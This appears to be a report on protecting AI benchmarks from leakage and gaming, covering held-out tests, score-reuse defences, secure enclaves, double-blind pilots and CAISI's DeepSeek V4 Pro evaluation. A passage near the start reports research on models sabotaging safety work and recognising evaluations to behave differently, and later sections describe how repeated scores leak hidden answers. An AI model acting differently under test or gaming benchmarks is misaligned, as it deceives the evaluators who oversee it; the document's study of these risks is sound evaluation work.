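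The requests in the test also have to resemble the ones that matter. For an ordinary skill, a fair sample of everyday questions is enough, because people care about the average. But someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the requests it handles badly. If a model accepts a harmful request 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Training on 500 published prompts may block those prompts and similar wordings but leave other approaches open.

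Finally, the model has to behave the same way outside the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tests whether models sabotage safety research, warns that a model may recognise an evaluation and act differently as a result. The researchers distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A model might suspect a test whenever it gets unusually high-stakes work. If it will get the same work in real use, it will be equally suspicious there, so the test remains a reasonable guide. Clues that exist only in the test environment, such as an unrealistic set of files, are a greater problem. To separate the two causes, the researchers collected records of real tasks for comparison.

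If training on published safety tests teaches models to recognise such clues, it could raise their scores without changing how they behave in real use. Keeping the prompts private would help a little, but a model could still detect that the files look artificial.

It therefore takes an experiment to find out whether the gains from safety training carry over to unseen tests. A developer could train a model against one published set and measure its rate of harmful replies before and after, both on that set and on an unseen one from different writers. Suppose the rate falls from 30% to 5% on the published set and from 30% to 20% on the unseen one. Then 40% of the improvement has carried over (10 of 25 percentage points).

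The published evidence is much weaker than that. Grok 4.20's results on xAI's internal chat test and on AgentHarm differed, which shows that a good score on one safety test doesn't guarantee a good score on another, but xAI didn't say how either score changed with training. Evidence from ability tests is also discouraging, since the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues got from reworded questions didn't extend to related benchmarks. Refusals may carry over better, since a general tendency to refuse help with crime could apply to many requests, but a separate experiment would need to test this.

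Until someone has run such experiments, an institute can treat a better score on a published safety test as evidence that the developer has fixed the faults that the test covers. To make a claim about other harmful requests, the institute needs a test that the developer did not train for.

### Tests that become too easy

Tests can saturate without any gaming, and public tests can do so quickly. Truong and colleagues note that models saturated GLUE, a public set of language tasks, within a year of its launch.

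Small differences near the top of a scale are hard to measure. Suppose two models would pass 97% and 98% of all possible bread items. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an institute would need to test each model on about 3,800 items. If the same models would pass 50% and 60% of the items in a harder test, about 380 items per model would be enough.

Keeping the problems private did not stop Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's difficult mathematics test FrontierMath, from becoming too easy. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two sets are not strictly comparable because Epoch had found errors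 in the original problems, but the corrections could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath's problems off the web, but *Strategic Evaluation* lists it among the benchmarks that OpenAI invested in developing. The result is therefore less independent than one from a company that had no part in the test. Even so, the cause of the high score hardly matters for saturation. Each of the 43 problems is worth about 2.3 points, so a better model has almost nothing left to gain.

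UK AISI's network range is a simulated computer network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Models went from never completing the attack to completing it in 6 of 10 runs by May 2026. This test is probably more private, since UK AISI's 2024 policy was to keep the details of its own tests confidential. However, that policy doesn't show who had seen this range.

The test is not saturated at six runs out of ten. A better model could still finish more often, and with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 31% to 83%. But the change shows how quickly a long test can stop being too hard. If a model must complete all 32 steps, and each succeeds independently with probability *q*, it finishes the whole attack with probability *q*³².

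| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

The calculation simplifies real attacks, in which a model can retry a failed step or find another route. But it suggests that a fairly small gain in reliability can take a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing. An institute can learn more from such a test by recording how far each run got, which would distinguish between models even when none of them finished.

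Saturation also matters less for some purposes than for others. A test on which the leading models all score 98% may still help a developer whose model scores 60% to study its failures and measure its progress. On a test of refusals, a perfect score is the aim, though an institute would want to confirm it with new requests. But once most capable models score near the top on a test of dangerous abilities, the test can no longer identify a model that is safe to release without further checks, and the institute needs a harder one.

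### How much of the decline secrecy can prevent

An institute can estimate why a test has lost value by comparing scores on three sets of test items about bread. It has published the first set and its scoring rule. It has held out the second, which uses the same format and rule. Different bakers wrote the third, which uses another format and an unpublished rule. Last year's model scored 50% on all three, so they appear equally difficult. This year's model scores 90% on the published set, 82% on the held-out set and 74% on the third.

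The 8-point gap between the published and held-out sets is probably due to exposure, and keeping the items private would have prevented it. The next 8 points probably come from practice with the format and scoring rule. Hiding the format and rule might have prevented some of that gain, at least until the company worked them out from repeated scores or similar public tests. The institute would need about 400 items in each set to measure gaps of this size reliably, and it could still miss habits that raise a model's scores on all three sets.

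The remaining 24 points are the best estimate of how much the model has improved at diagnosing loaves. Keeping the test secret would not have prevented that improvement, and the institute would not have wanted it to. If the models keep improving at that rate, the institute will soon need loaves that are harder to diagnose.

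## How a held-out test is run without leaking

Items about harder loaves cost money to write, so the institute wants a held-out test to stay usable for several models. To do that, it has to keep developers from seeing the items at any stage, from the first draft to the final report. The risk of a leak is usually greatest when the institute sends the items to a company's model, but they can also leak before and after.

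### Before the model arrives

Protection starts with the people who write the test items, because they see them first. MLCommons, an organisation that builds AI benchmarks, holds some prompts of its safety test AILuminate in reserve. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and that MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with the working groups that defined the test's hazards. The AI Security Institute divides its own staff into named groups that see only what their work requires. It uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test.

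A well-meaning baker can undo these precautions by pasting a draft question into a commercial chatbot to check the spelling. The chatbot's company then has the question, and probably the answer too.

Collecting baselines carries a similar risk. A score of 70% means little unless readers know how people or other models score on the same items. UK AISI compares new models with experts, non-experts or other leading models. For the model comparisons, it has periodically run its tests on publicly available systems. If it ran the bread test on five companies' models this way, all five would receive the items before the official test began. It could use open-weight models for the comparison, or set aside a batch of items for baselines and accept that these may leak.

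UK AISI keeps the tasks it uses to tune its prompts separate from the tasks it reports, for the same reason that the bread test had 295 tuning items and 100 final ones. The separation also limits leaks. If staff try 20 versions of the instructions on the tuning items, they send the company each of those items 20 times, or 5,900 prompts in total, but they send each final item only once. The institute can keep using the tuning items for tuning but should never move them into a later final set.

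Similar items should go on the same side of the split. Suppose the sunken-loaf question is used for tuning, and a question about a collapsed brioche, with the same two causes, is in the final test. Instructions that staff have adjusted to suit the first question will also help with the second, so the final score will be too high.

UK AISI sometimes trains a model further on questions and answers in the test's subject to find out what a determined user could get from it. With a closed model, this means uploading both the questions and the answers to the company's computers, so the training material should not include anything the institute wants to use for scoring.

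Staff also need to fix their plan before they see the model. UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments, along with a draft report of the results, before it starts setting up the model for testing. It compares this to preregistration, the practice in medicine and psychology of recording a study's methods in advance. The plan covers:

- the background, including how the ability under test could lead to harm
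- the tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis
- guidelines for getting the model's best performance
- the general form of the results, including the headline claims that staff expect to make

The plan leaves the final prompts and settings open, because staff can't choose them without trying the model. UK AISI adopted this procedure partly to save time, since a release may be only days away. The procedure also makes results harder to manipulate, because staff must choose the rule for combining repeated attempts before they can see which one gives the most striking result.

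### Access to the model, and what the company can store

UK AISI asks for more access than an ordinary customer gets: a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, control over the other safeguards, the means to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. Better access improves the test but also creates more ways for information to leak. For example, a company engineer who helps UK AISI work out why a model keeps failing a chemistry task will learn something about the task.

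The length of the test affects exposure too. UK AISI's plan has three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a dangerous rise in ability, staff spend another week or two on manual work. A serious concern can lead to several weeks of expert attacks and perhaps a study with human participants. UK AISI designed the tiers to meet deadlines, but they also let staff avoid showing their most sensitive scenarios to every model. However, UK AISI had not established when a reassuring result in a quick test makes the slower ones unnecessary, so it might miss a danger by holding back the expert scenarios.

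The company that runs a closed model may store the prompts it receives to investigate crashes, calculate bills or look for misuse. UK AISI therefore cites non-logging guarantees, in which the company promises not to store them, as one way evaluators can protect their tests.

Researchers have often used commercial models without any such promise. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published papers which estimated that researchers in 42% of them may have accidentally given test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. They had used the models under terms that let OpenAI improve them with users' conversations. The estimate covers all the data OpenAI could have used, whether or not it trained on them. Both models are now old, but a prompt sent to a company today under similar terms carries the same risk.

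A non-logging guarantee has to cover backups, error reports and outside hosting companies as well as the main record of conversations. Misuse monitoring is particularly difficult to handle because an institute's questions about poisons look just like the requests a company wants to catch. The company can exempt the institute's account from monitoring, but this creates an account with weakened safeguards and no records, which would be very useful to anyone who stole access to it.

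*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written by Google DeepMind staff, says that zero-logging systems and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". *Double Blind Evals*, to which all three also contributed, warns that prompts could still slip into later training by accident. The two statements are compatible. Companies may have kept every promise so far, but an institute can't inspect their systems to make sure. Unless it has some other protection, an institute would be prudent to treat any items it has sent to a closed model as semi-private from then on.

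The institute can test an open-weight model without sending the developer anything, because it can download the weights and run the test on its own machines. Rajore and colleagues point out that other people then have to trust the institute to run the model properly. NIST has a similar arrangement for face recognition, in which companies hand over their software. The makers of leading closed models are much less willing to hand over theirs. Some outside evaluators get weights for work that requires them, such as studying a model's internal activity, but Trask and colleagues know of none that has received a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark private.

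### Scoring, and what to tell the developer

Marking a test can expose more than running it, because a judge model needs the rubric as well as the question and the reply. If the institute uses a commercial model as its judge, it sends the rubric to the company that runs it, though it never sent the rubric to the company whose model it is testing. It can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on its own machines. That judge may mark less well, but the institute can measure how much worse it is by comparing its marks with the bakers' marks.

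UK AISI sometimes gives partial credit or divides a difficult task into milestones, so that a score shows how close a model is to succeeding. The developer can also learn more about the task from detailed scores, so the institute may want to record them all and share only some.

When the AI Security Institute described its first year of testing, it was still deciding how much to share and how to disclose findings that might be relevant to national security. The choices for the bread test might look like this.

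| What the institute tells the company | What the company can do with it | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| The overall score of 70% | Compare the model with others | Very little, if the company gets only one score |
| Separate scores for naming causes and suggesting a check | Find the weaker skill | Some secrecy about the scoring rule |
| A description of the fault, with a newly written example | Train the model to suggest checks | Some secrecy about the scoring rule |
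| The 30 failed items with transcripts | Study every failure | 30 items, and the use of the other 70 for testing this model again |

The new example in the third row is often the best compromise. A baker can write it in perhaps an hour, and the company can learn exactly what is wrong without seeing a real test item.

As the last row shows, handing over the 30 failures also makes the other 70 items unusable for the next test. If the institute replaced only the failures and tested the company's next version on all 100 items, the 70 it kept would all be items that the old version had passed. A new version that gave the same answers as before would pass those 70 and, on average, 21 of the 30 new ones, for a score of 91%. The model would appear to have improved by 21 points when it had not improved, so the institute has to score the new version on a full set of fresh items.

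### What repeated scores give away

The best of several scores is partly luck, as with the 27 models entered in the bread test, and that luck can mislead the developer as well as its customers. Suppose a company sends the institute twenty variants of its model, each with a true pass rate of 50% on failed-loaf questions, and the institute tests them all on the same 200 items. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 6.6 points, too high. The company sees a variant at 56.6%, concludes that it has found an improvement and discards the rest.

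In practice, the errors will not be independent, because variants of one model tend to pass the same items. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the excess halves to 3.3 points. But the company may then build and submit twenty more variants based on the winner. The winner's answers happen to suit these 200 items, and its successors will probably keep many of those answers, so the excess from luck can grow from round to round.

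A determined entrant can learn about the correct answers more quickly. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes one such attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants receive the questions and send in their answers. Suppose there are 200 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits 101 sheets of random answers. By chance, the sheets' scores will differ from 50% by an average of 2.8 points. The entrant reverses all the answers on any sheet that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across the 101 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 71%, because each score contains a little information about the correct answers and the majority vote combines it.

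The attack would work less well on a government test, because a company that submits a model can't choose the answer to each hidden question. But the company can still slowly learn which changes to the model raise the score.

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to that margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score. In the twenty-variant example, with a previous best of 50% and independent errors, at least one variant would still pass a 5-point margin by luck about four times in five. A 10-point margin would reduce that to about one time in twenty, but the company would get no credit for a real improvement of 8 points. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin by comparing two submissions item by item, which suits closely related models better.

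They prove that the announced best score stays close to the true one even if the entrant uses each result to plan the next submission. For *k* submissions and *n* items, the error is at most a constant times:

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

Leaving out the constant, that comes to about 35 points for twenty submissions on a 200-item test, and 11 points for the same number on a 10,000-item test. The guarantee is almost useless for a test of a few hundred items, though the method may work better in practice.

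Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). It needs a practice set that the developer can use freely and a hidden set of the same kind. When the developer asks for a score, the institute compares the model's results on the two sets. The institute returns the practice score if the results are close, and otherwise returns the hidden score with a small random amount added.

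For example, the institute might allow a gap of about 10 points between practice and hidden scores. If a variant scores 62% on the practice items and 58% on the hidden ones, the institute returns 62%, which the company already knew. If another scores 75% and 55%, the institute returns the hidden score changed by a small random amount, such as 56%. The company learns that this variant has fitted the practice items too closely, but the random amount makes it hard to work out the effect of any one hidden item. The institute also varies the 10-point limit slightly at random, and it stops answering after it has returned a set number of these altered hidden scores.

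This lets honest developers ask many questions without exposing much of the hidden set, because most replies contain almost no information about it. But a reply of 62% may be several points from the true score on the hidden set, so the institute would need another set of items for any result it wanted to publish.

The institute can also limit submissions, which is easier to explain to companies. In the example with equal variants and independent errors, the best of 100 scores would be 8.9 points too high on average, the best of 20 would be 6.6 points too high, and the best of three 3.0 points. The limit therefore has to be very low to reduce the effect of luck much. A limit does more to hinder an entrant who learns from each score. With 21 random answer sheets instead of 101, the combined sheet in the competition attack scores about 60% instead of 71%. The institute would need to know who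 is behind each submission, or a company could enter extra models through its partners.

An institute that tests a few unreleased models each year can easily keep to a low limit. A programme that invites any developer to submit models, as NIST's AITE does, has more reason to set a formal one. In either case, the best check is to score the chosen variant once on unused items, where the company's score would on average fall from a lucky 56.6% to 50%.

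### How protected hardware works

Rules about scores don't protect the prompts that reach the company's computers. Some evaluators hope to solve that problem with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer puts its model into the enclave, the tester puts in the questions, and neither sees what the other has contributed. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, free software for organising such tests. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which is outlined below.

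1. The developer and the tester agree on a test. One of them rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud provider and starts it. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special control over it.
2. The processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. If the cloud provider's staff inspected the memory chips, they would find only scrambled data.
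3. The processor produces a hash of the software in the enclave, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software. It signs the hash with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expected. This check is called attestation. A match is evidence that a genuine chip is running the agreed software.
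5. The developer sends its weights and the code that runs the model through an encrypted connection. The tester sends its questions and marking code in the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, which may have trade secrets blacked out. A program checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
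7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed should have them. The machine then shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The parties can set up the test to output only a total score, or to give the tester every reply in encrypted form. They can write their code without seeing each other's secrets by first exchanging mock versions of them, such as a few invented questions in the right format.

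Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether the questions are good or whether the weights are the same ones the company gives its customers. The two sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer to keep its secrets and not to conspire with the cloud provider. A flaw in any layer of the software could also expose the data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that earlier protected chips had several known weaknesses, including side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as how long a computation takes.

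Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the tester keep their secrets on their own machines and compute the result by exchanging messages that look random. Rajore and colleagues compared this method with a protected chip on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. An ordinary run took 0.0530 seconds per item, the protected chip took 0.0535, and the cryptographic method took 12.3. At those speeds, the full set of 5,153 items would take less than five minutes on the protected chip. With cryptography, it would take almost 18 hours and the two machines would exchange about 199 terabytes of data. The cryptographic method also requires both parties to know the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret. For models many times larger than Llama 2, only protected chips look practical at present.

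### The pilots so far

OpenMined first tried the method on an AI evaluation in 2024, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They used stand-ins for both secrets. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing models when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) names no model, dataset or cost, and doesn't specify whom the parties to a test would have to trust. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards, including ways to measure AI's effect on productivity.

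Google DeepMind then allowed two outside organizations to test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and announced the results of the pilot in August 2026. The testers were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the tests as double-blind because the testers couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

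| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; Google has not given its size |
| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Reserved AILuminate prompts for AVERI, and a private set on harmful content in Singapore; numbers not given |
| Computer | NVIDIA H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud | One NVIDIA H100 chip on Google's cloud |
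| Time and cost | 28 minutes, of which 71 seconds went on transfer and computing; no price given | Neither given |
| Parties still to trust | The chip makers, and the Microsoft and NVIDIA services that checked the attestation | The chip makers, Google's attestation service, and Google code that the testers could not fully inspect |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its largest version has only about 1.5 billion parameters. The H100 chip in the Gemini test has 80 gigabytes of memory. If all of Gemini's weights fit in that memory at one byte each, the model could have at most about 80 billion parameters.

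Computing took very little of the 28 minutes in the 2024 pilot. The participants spent most of that time agreeing on the code and approving it, although they were all on the same call and had only five rows of harmless data. Lawyers and security staff would take much longer over a secret model and a dangerous test. Trask and colleagues likewise found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle in 2026. They put the loss of computing speed at less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says AVERI took no payment for its part, but gives no figure for the staff time.

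The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, so it is much better evidence that companies will accept the method. But its security fell short of the full design. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud provider, and in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested. Google's service also signed and verified the attestation reports. Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the operating software from source to check that it matched the published version, because building it requires private signing keys.

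The code review was incomplete too. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work, so Google kept some of its own code, which nobody outside could inspect or restrict to the approved list. That code handled the test prompts in readable form inside the enclave. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The system was designed to prevent this, and the enclave protects much better than a non-logging promise against an engineer who stores the prompts by mistake. It protects less well against a company that deliberately tries to read them, because testers still have to trust some of that company's code and its checking service. Testers would need to trust the company less if they used another provider's cloud, as the 2024 pilot did, but Google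 would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines and rely on the enclave to protect them.

Neither Google nor the testers published a safety score for Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI decrypted and marked its own results, then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a little numerical data. Outsiders therefore know that the procedure can be completed, but not how the model did. Google could not read the replies, so it had to rely on AVERI's account of any faults.

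The next step is to use the method on larger models. Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, which would require many connected chips. Engineers have begun to measure larger systems. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compares identical runs with the protection switched on and off, including runs of a 229-billion-parameter model on eight chips in one computer. More chips also bring new risks, and Trask and colleagues warn in their account of the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a secret model.

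Tests of agents will be harder to run in an enclave than lists of questions. An agent that attacks a simulated network, or downloads software to finish a programming task, needs connections to other machines. The enclave protects the questions partly by blocking such connections. The testers could put the simulated network inside the protected system, but both sides would then have much more code to review. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to matter most for cybersecurity and for government bodies, whose tests often involve agents of this kind.

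## Whether a score from an unseen test can be trusted

Hiding a test's questions from developers also hides them from readers of the results, who have to decide whether to believe a score they can't reproduce. An example is from May 2026, when CAISI used two held-out tests to help place a Chinese model further behind its American competitors than the model's developer had.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

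DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) compares it with American models on nine benchmarks and concludes that it was about eight months behind the frontier, with results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

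The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek itself estimated in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model trailed the best ones by about three to six months. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore disagree less than CAISI's comparison suggests.

One of the held-out tests is PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. In it, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation also publishes practice puzzles to show the format (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so developers can prepare for the type of puzzle without seeing the hidden ones. CAISI calls both tests uncontaminated, but notes that a few outside parties may have seen the hidden ARC puzzles.

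| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
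| Three mathematics tests, average | 98% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| CAISI's overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the hacking test and the two held-out tests. On the other six tests, it is ahead or at most 5 points behind.

### From nine scores to one rating

CAISI combines the scores with a method from exam marking called item response theory. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that:

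probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then scaled them so that a 400-point difference in capability means a tenfold difference in the odds of success.

Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek, so its odds of solving any given task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) should be 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, Opus should solve it about 76% of the time. If DeepSeek solves it 10% of the time, Opus should solve it about 26% of the time.

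None of the nine benchmark scores shows a gap that large. On PortBench, 60% against 44% gives odds of less than 2 to 1. The gaps are smaller because the 3-to-1 figure applies to single tasks, while a benchmark includes many tasks that are easy or impossible for both models. Suppose both models pass 60 of 100 benchmark items and fail another 20 every time. On the remaining 20, DeepSeek passes half and Opus passes 76%. Their overall scores would be 70% and 75%, only five points apart.

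The method also assumes that one number can describe a model in every subject. If so, Opus should have the better chance on every task, but DeepSeek scored higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. Those leads are small enough to be luck, but they could also mean that DeepSeek is better at mathematics and worse at hacking. In that case, its overall rating depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, and a plain average with those weights puts DeepSeek 7.7 points behind Opus. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally reduces the gap to 4.8 points, because mathematics then makes up a third of the total.

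The rating can be roughly converted into months. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5, whose level DeepSeek had reached, and is rated about 200 points higher than GPT-5, which suggests American models were gaining about 33 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek's rating is 28 points, or less than a month of progress, but it covers only statistical uncertainty. If unsuitable settings had lowered DeepSeek's rating by 100 points, its true lag would be closer to five months than eight.

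### Why DeepSeek's score fell on PortBench

DeepSeek scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the hidden PortBench. Several American models also did much worse on PortBench, so DeepSeek's gap doesn't by itself show that it trained on the public test. The table adds three models from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese open-weight model.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Fall in points |
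|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 34 |

GPT-5.4 mini, the American model with the rating closest to DeepSeek's, fell by 32 points. DeepSeek's fall is therefore about what one would expect from a model at its level, and is not by itself evidence of contamination.

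The comparison doesn't rule out contamination in DeepSeek's public score either. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that other American models could recall the benchmark's official repairs, so GPT-5.4 mini's public score may be inflated too. The comparison is also imprecise. CAISI's standard errors for DeepSeek's two scores combine to about 6 points. If the errors for GPT-5.4 mini are similar, the 2-point difference between the two models' drops in score has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Contamination could have raised DeepSeek's public score by 10 points more than GPT-5.4 mini's without being detectable in this comparison.

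Task difficulty could explain much of the fall, since weaker models may find rewriting a whole program disproportionately harder than repairing one fault. SWE-bench Verified also compresses the differences between good models. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 82 of its 500 tasks, and if models normally fail those, their scores will bunch together below about 84%. A test with fewer faults could separate the same models' scores more. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 mini by only 8 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 37 on PortBench, and these effects could produce that difference even if nobody had trained on either test.

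Test settings also affect scores. DeepSeek reported almost identical SWE-bench Verified scores for its own model and Opus 4.6 (80.6% and 80.8%), but CAISI measured a 5-point gap (74% and 79%). CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and the amount of text a model may process.

CAISI limits how much a model can write and read on each task with a budget of "weighted tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). It counts all the tokens a model writes, 23% of the new ones it reads, and 2% of everything it reads, including repeats. A model that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 400,000 are new, uses 592,000 weighted tokens, more than the 500,000 allowed for a SWE-bench task. The same limit applies to every model, but one that reasons at length will reach it sooner. CAISI doesn't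 report how often DeepSeek reached it.

The wording of the instructions can affect a score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short prompt from the developer with instructions for laying out the answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower.

The last explanation is the choice of benchmarks, since DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report and CAISI chose different ones. Later comparisons also gave varied answers. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, based on LiveBench, that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on benchmark scores. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Opus 5.5.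 These estimates concern later models, so they can't settle the argument about V4 Pro, but they could easily leave readers with different impressions of whether the race is nearly level.

Hidden tests can also give conflicting results. In November 2026, the Israeli firm A Security tested seven models on web applications it had built for the test, with 14 planted vulnerabilities in each set. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% in every run, more than any model from Google, xAI or OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%. That is a difference of one vulnerability, 13 against 12, so the ranking is fragile. Still, no model could have trained on the test, and DeepSeek did not trail on it.

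### A comparison that could settle it

CAISI could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause of the fall | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Contamination | SWE-bench Verified against new repair tasks of the same kind, written after the models were trained |
| Task difficulty | PortBench and SWE-bench Verified on models known to have seen neither, or on human programmers |
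| Test settings | The same tasks with CAISI's agent software and with the developer's, at several budgets |
| Choice of benchmarks | Hidden tests of the same skills from an unconnected tester |

The comparison with new repair tasks matters most for the accusation against DeepSeek. CAISI would run DeepSeek and an uncontaminated reference model on both sets, with identical settings, and calculate:

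extra inflation = (old score − new score) for DeepSeek − (old score − new score) for the reference model

If the new tasks happen to be harder, both DeepSeek and the reference model should lose points, so comparing their drops should roughly cancel out the difference in difficulty. Any extra drop for DeepSeek is then the advantage it had only on the old tasks. A suitable reference model would be hard to find, because SWE-bench Verified has been public since 2024 and a model old enough not to have trained on its tasks may be too weak to solve many of them.

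For such a study to have an 80% chance of detecting 10 points of inflation, CAISI would also need about 380 tasks in each set, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on the same task. PortBench is probably much smaller. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's PortBench score a standard error of 4.5 points, which implies no more than about 120 tasks if the model attempted them all.

Between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the SWE-bench Verified score rose by 8 points and the PortBench score by less than 1. PortBench's imprecision may explain this better than contamination does, since a real improvement of 10 points between the two versions could go unnoticed. Anyone who treats DeepSeek's gap between public and hidden scores as proof of contamination should suspect Anthropic too.

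### The case against believing CAISI

Critics complain that outsiders can't inspect the hidden items and that the government running the test wants a particular result. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by enraged_camel made both points about DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The commenter wrote that, on an uncharitable reading, American models had done best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter preferred another explanation, that DeepSeek had tuned the model for public tests, but thought a Chinese-led evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

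Official statements show a political interest in CAISI's results. The president's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST's announcement quoted Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI. He used the results to argue for American models, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

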